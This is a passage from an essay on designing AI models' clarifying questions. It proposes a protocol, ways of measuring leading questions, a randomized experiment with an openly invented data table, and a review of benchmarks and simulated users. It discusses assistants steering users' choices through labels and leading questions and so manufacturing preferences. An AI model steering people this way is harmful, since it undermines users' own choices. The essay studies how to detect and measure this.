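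The assistant corrects this, asks some caterers for prices, and tells him it won't book anything until he has looked at the plan again. Two days later his sister mentions that their mother wants to bake her own cake, and he takes dessert off the caterer's list.

The son had to write eight replies, whereas the original question needed one click. The assistant also influenced him by choosing which of his phrases to follow up and by suggesting the caterer, so he might have chosen differently if it had mentioned something else. But the record shows which parts of the plan came from him, and he has had the chance to object to the rest.

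### When to skip most of it

Suppose someone asks an assistant for a short script to rename 200 holiday photos by date. The new names could contain hyphens or underscores. This choice is far too minor to justify asking the user for a free account of his preferences, and even one balanced question would be a nuisance. The assistant should use hyphens, say so in a line, and make the choice easy to change.

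A simple rule is to ask only when a wrong guess would cost the user more, on average, than answering the question. If one user in ten would object to hyphens and it takes 30 seconds to switch, guessing costs an average of three seconds, while reading and answering a question might take ten. In practice, the assistant could work through these checks in order:

1. If the user's files or earlier instructions contain the answer, use it.
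2. If a wrong guess would be easy to notice and undo, guess, and tell the user it was a guess.
3. If a mistake would be costly, but the user surely knows the answer and a short list covers every possibility, ask one balanced closed question.
4. Otherwise, begin with the free account.

In the photo example, the assistant should ask a closed question about whether to rename the originals or make renamed copies, because the user may not be able to recover the old names. Police make a similar exception. One officer quoted by the College of Policing asks direct closed questions when events are moving fast, for instance to learn whether colleagues should be pursuing someone.

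*iPrefBench* (2026) tests whether assistants on mobile phones can tell which missing details they could infer from a user's history and which only the user can supply. It makes sense not to ask twice, but the first check is weak if the user's earlier choice came from a leading question, because an assistant that relies on that choice will repeat the mistake without asking anything. The assistant should therefore treat an old choice as a guess about what the user wants when the stakes are higher than before.

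Users should be able to shorten the protocol by saying "just decide". *HumanAgencyBench* accepts that experienced users may know their request is ambiguous and still prefer an immediate answer. In the first study by Kim and colleagues, people began to form preferences about how the system should ask as they gained experience with it, so an assistant shouldn't fix its way of asking on the first day. Even in a short exchange, the assistant should record which choices it made itself and let users change them, since neither requires any effort from users until they need it.

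### Counting the questions an assistant asks

Developers first need to know whether an assistant follows the protocol, and software can do much of the counting of question types. In *Automated Question Type Coding of Forensic Interviews and Trial Testimony*, Szojka, Yashraj and Lyon trained a small language model on questions that interviewers and lawyers had asked children in sexual abuse cases. The full set contained 351,920 utterances from 1,435 interviews and 416 trials. The model sorts utterances into four types: invitations, "wh-" questions (roughly the same as directive questions), option-posing questions and remarks that aren't questions.

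The model agreed with human coders on 95% of 52,354 previously unseen utterances, with a kappa of 0.93, far better than the 0.45 for the program that scored GPT-4 Turbo's interviews with simulated children. Two people then recoded the disputed utterances without seeing either earlier code, and found that the original human coders had been wrong more often than the model. The original coders had correctly identified only 23% of the disputed invitations, compared with the model's 71%, often because they mistook cued invitations for "wh-" questions. Correcting these errors raised agreement to 98% and kappa to 0.97. These figures are probably slightly too high, because nobody rechecked the utterances on which the model and the original coders had agreed, and both could have been wrong. The model takes less than a minute to code an interview, while people need between half an hour and several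 hours.

The model doesn't identify leading questions, however. It would presumably class "How would you like to decorate the rooftop?" as an ordinary "wh-" question even if nobody had mentioned a rooftop. In its training data, human coders coded only the last question in each turn, so "A rooftop party? Tell me more" might count as an invitation. The data also came from courtrooms and interviews with children, not from assistants that show labelled buttons. Before relying on the model, developers should have people code several hundred questions from real assistants and check how often the model's codes match theirs.

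A second program could look for leading questions by comparing each question with what the user had already said and flagging any assumed detail the user hadn't mentioned. It could also record who first mentioned each part of the final plan. In the original birthday conversation, the assistant brought up the venue. In the new one, the son brought up lunch at home and the assistant brought up the caterer. A high share of ideas from the assistant isn't necessarily a fault, since some users ask to be surprised, but it is a reason to check the conversation for leading questions.

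### Measuring what the wording did

Researchers have to assign people at random to different versions of the questions, preferably about a decision with several reasonable answers, because a transcript can't show what a user would have said to a different question. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) describes a suitable design, in which 240 people made investment decisions and an AI argued for one of six possible rankings. The researchers measured how far people's own rankings changed during the conversation, without assuming that any ranking was correct. Ranking the options beforehand may itself create a preference, so some participants should skip that step.

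For clarifying questions, researchers could vary the order of the options, the position of the "(Recommended)" label and the contents of the list. Varying the contents would also test the "none of these" option. If researchers left the garden off the list for some people, those who wanted a garden should choose "none of these". If those people chose a rooftop or a restaurant instead, the option would have failed to keep the list from steering them.

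Suppose 400 volunteers are each planning a parent's birthday. They first give a free account, then choose from the same three venues, described with the same facts. A coin toss decides whether the rooftop or the garden gets the label. A week later, someone asks them again in neutral words. The data are invented, and the last two rows show two possible results of the follow-up.

| People who named or chose a rooftop | Label on the rooftop (200 people) | Label on the garden (200 people) | Gap |
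|---|---|---|---|
| In the free account | 20 | 20 | 0 points |
| From the list | 120 | 60 | 30 points |
| A week later, first outcome | 64 | 60 | 2 points |
| A week later, second outcome | 112 | 60 | 26 points |

Moving the label changed the share choosing a rooftop by 30 percentage points, with a margin of error of about nine points. If the label never put anyone off, about 60 of the 120 rooftop choices in the first group depended on it, though the data can't show which 60.

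Comparing choices with the free accounts alone would have overstated the problem. Only 20 of the 120 people who chose a rooftop had mentioned one unprompted, so the question might seem to have planted the other 100 choices. But in the other group, 60 people chose a rooftop even though the label was on the garden, and at least 40 of them hadn't mentioned one either. Like the business students, they had probably recognised something they wanted when they saw it.

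The initial 30-point gap is the same in both outcomes, so we can't tell from it whether the label changed what people wanted or only what they answered. In the first outcome the gap nearly disappears, which suggests that most of the people the label influenced had just gone along with it, while in the second most of the gap remains. A coin toss decided where the label went, so people can't have learned anything about the venues from it. Any lasting wish for a rooftop that the label caused is therefore a manufactured preference.

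Even the second outcome doesn't prove that people's wishes changed, because some might remember their answer and want to be consistent. Researchers could reduce this by giving the later answer real consequences, as Conlon and Schwardmann did when they asked people whether they wanted the same chatbot again and told them that a random 1% would get what they chose. A small gap after a week isn't entirely reassuring either, because someone might want the rooftop for only three days and pay the deposit in that time.

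A follow-up also needs a comparison group, because preferences can drift for other reasons. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports an experiment in which people talked to an AI every day for 28 days. The share who preferred AI for discussing personal issues rose from 31.6% to 43.2% among those assigned to personal conversations, and went from 20.2% to 19.0% among those assigned to other subjects. Without the second group, the researchers couldn't have ruled out that a month of using AI for any purpose caused the rise.

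An experiment like the one with the label deceives its participants, so researchers would have to explain it afterwards, and a company shouldn't try it on customers planning real parties. The protocol would be easier to test. Researchers could give some people the full sequence, others a list, and others an openly stated guess, then count how many still wanted the plan later and measure how long each method took. They should also plant errors in some plans, as Zheng and colleagues did, because people may feel so well understood after nine steps of careful questions that they check the plan even less. The protocol isn't worth the effort if that happens, or if people who go through it abandon their plans as often as those who only saw a list.

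User satisfaction would be a poor substitute for these measures. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI assistants, found that users gave higher approval to the interactions with more potential to disempower them.

### What existing benchmarks can and can't show

*HumanAgencyBench* tests six behaviours, including asking clarifying questions and avoiding value manipulation. For each behaviour, a language model wrote 500 messages from imaginary users. The assistant replies once to each message, and another model scores the reply by deducting points from ten. These scores agreed moderately well with the average human judgement (0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement). Individual people agreed less closely with the average of the others (0.32).

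The main limitation is that the user never answers, so the test can't show what a real person would have said next. An assistant loses four points if its questions miss the most important gap in the request, but "A party, right?" would avoid this penalty because it addresses that gap. In the value manipulation test, the imaginary users hold odd values, such as a fondness for palindromes, and the assistant scores well if it respects these values instead of pushing the user towards something like money. This measures whether the assistant pushes against a value the user has already stated, whereas the son had not yet said what he wanted.

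Another approach is to measure who leads the work. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) applied a five-level scale to about 250,000 conversations and found that the human led, with the AI assisting, in 72% of them. But the scale doesn't record who suggested an idea. If a son planning a party accepts the assistant's suggestion of a rooftop and then directs the guest list, the menu and the music, he is still leading.

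Most benchmarks for clarifying questions test whether the assistant discovers something the researchers decided in advance. *AskBench*, introduced in *When and What to Ask* (2026), checks the assistant's questions against a set of missing points. In *UserBench* (2025), a simulated traveller has fixed preferences and reveals one when the assistant asks about the right subject, or after several turns without progress.

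*AcCoRD* (2026) is more realistic, because some of its simulated users form a preference only when the assistant tells them something relevant. A person shopping for running shoes, for example, may not know about carbon-fibre plates until the assistant mentions a shoe that has one. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest of the five models tested, satisfied all of a user's preferences less than 30% of the time, though newer models have since replaced it. Telling the models to reason about their uncertainty didn't help. But the researchers decided in advance which preferences each user could form, so, as with the shoppers in CoShop, the assistant can't create a different one.

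If researchers ran the label experiment on simulated users like these, the gap would be zero for every assistant, even one that creates preferences in real people.

A designer could instead tell the simulated users to be suggestible, but the results would then depend on how suggestible the designer had made them. Current simulations also differ from real people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people who played customers in 165 customer-service tasks. On a 100-point scale of similarity to real people, the best simulation scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. The simulated users were too cooperative, gave too much information at once and lacked genuine uncertainty. Uncertainty is one of the main reasons people accept a suggestion, so simulated users who lack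 it are poor subjects for this test.

More capable models did not reliably make better simulated users, and *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that an assistant's results can depend on which model plays the user. A simulated user can also spoil a test of questioning by volunteering information the assistant is supposed to ask for. In an example from *UserProxyBench* (2026), the simulated user gives its phone number before the assistant asks for it.

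Simulated users are still a cheap way to check the assistant's own behaviour, such as whether it asks users to describe what they want in their own words before offering a list of options. To learn whether the assistant's questions change what people want, researchers need to test it with real users and ask them again later what they want.
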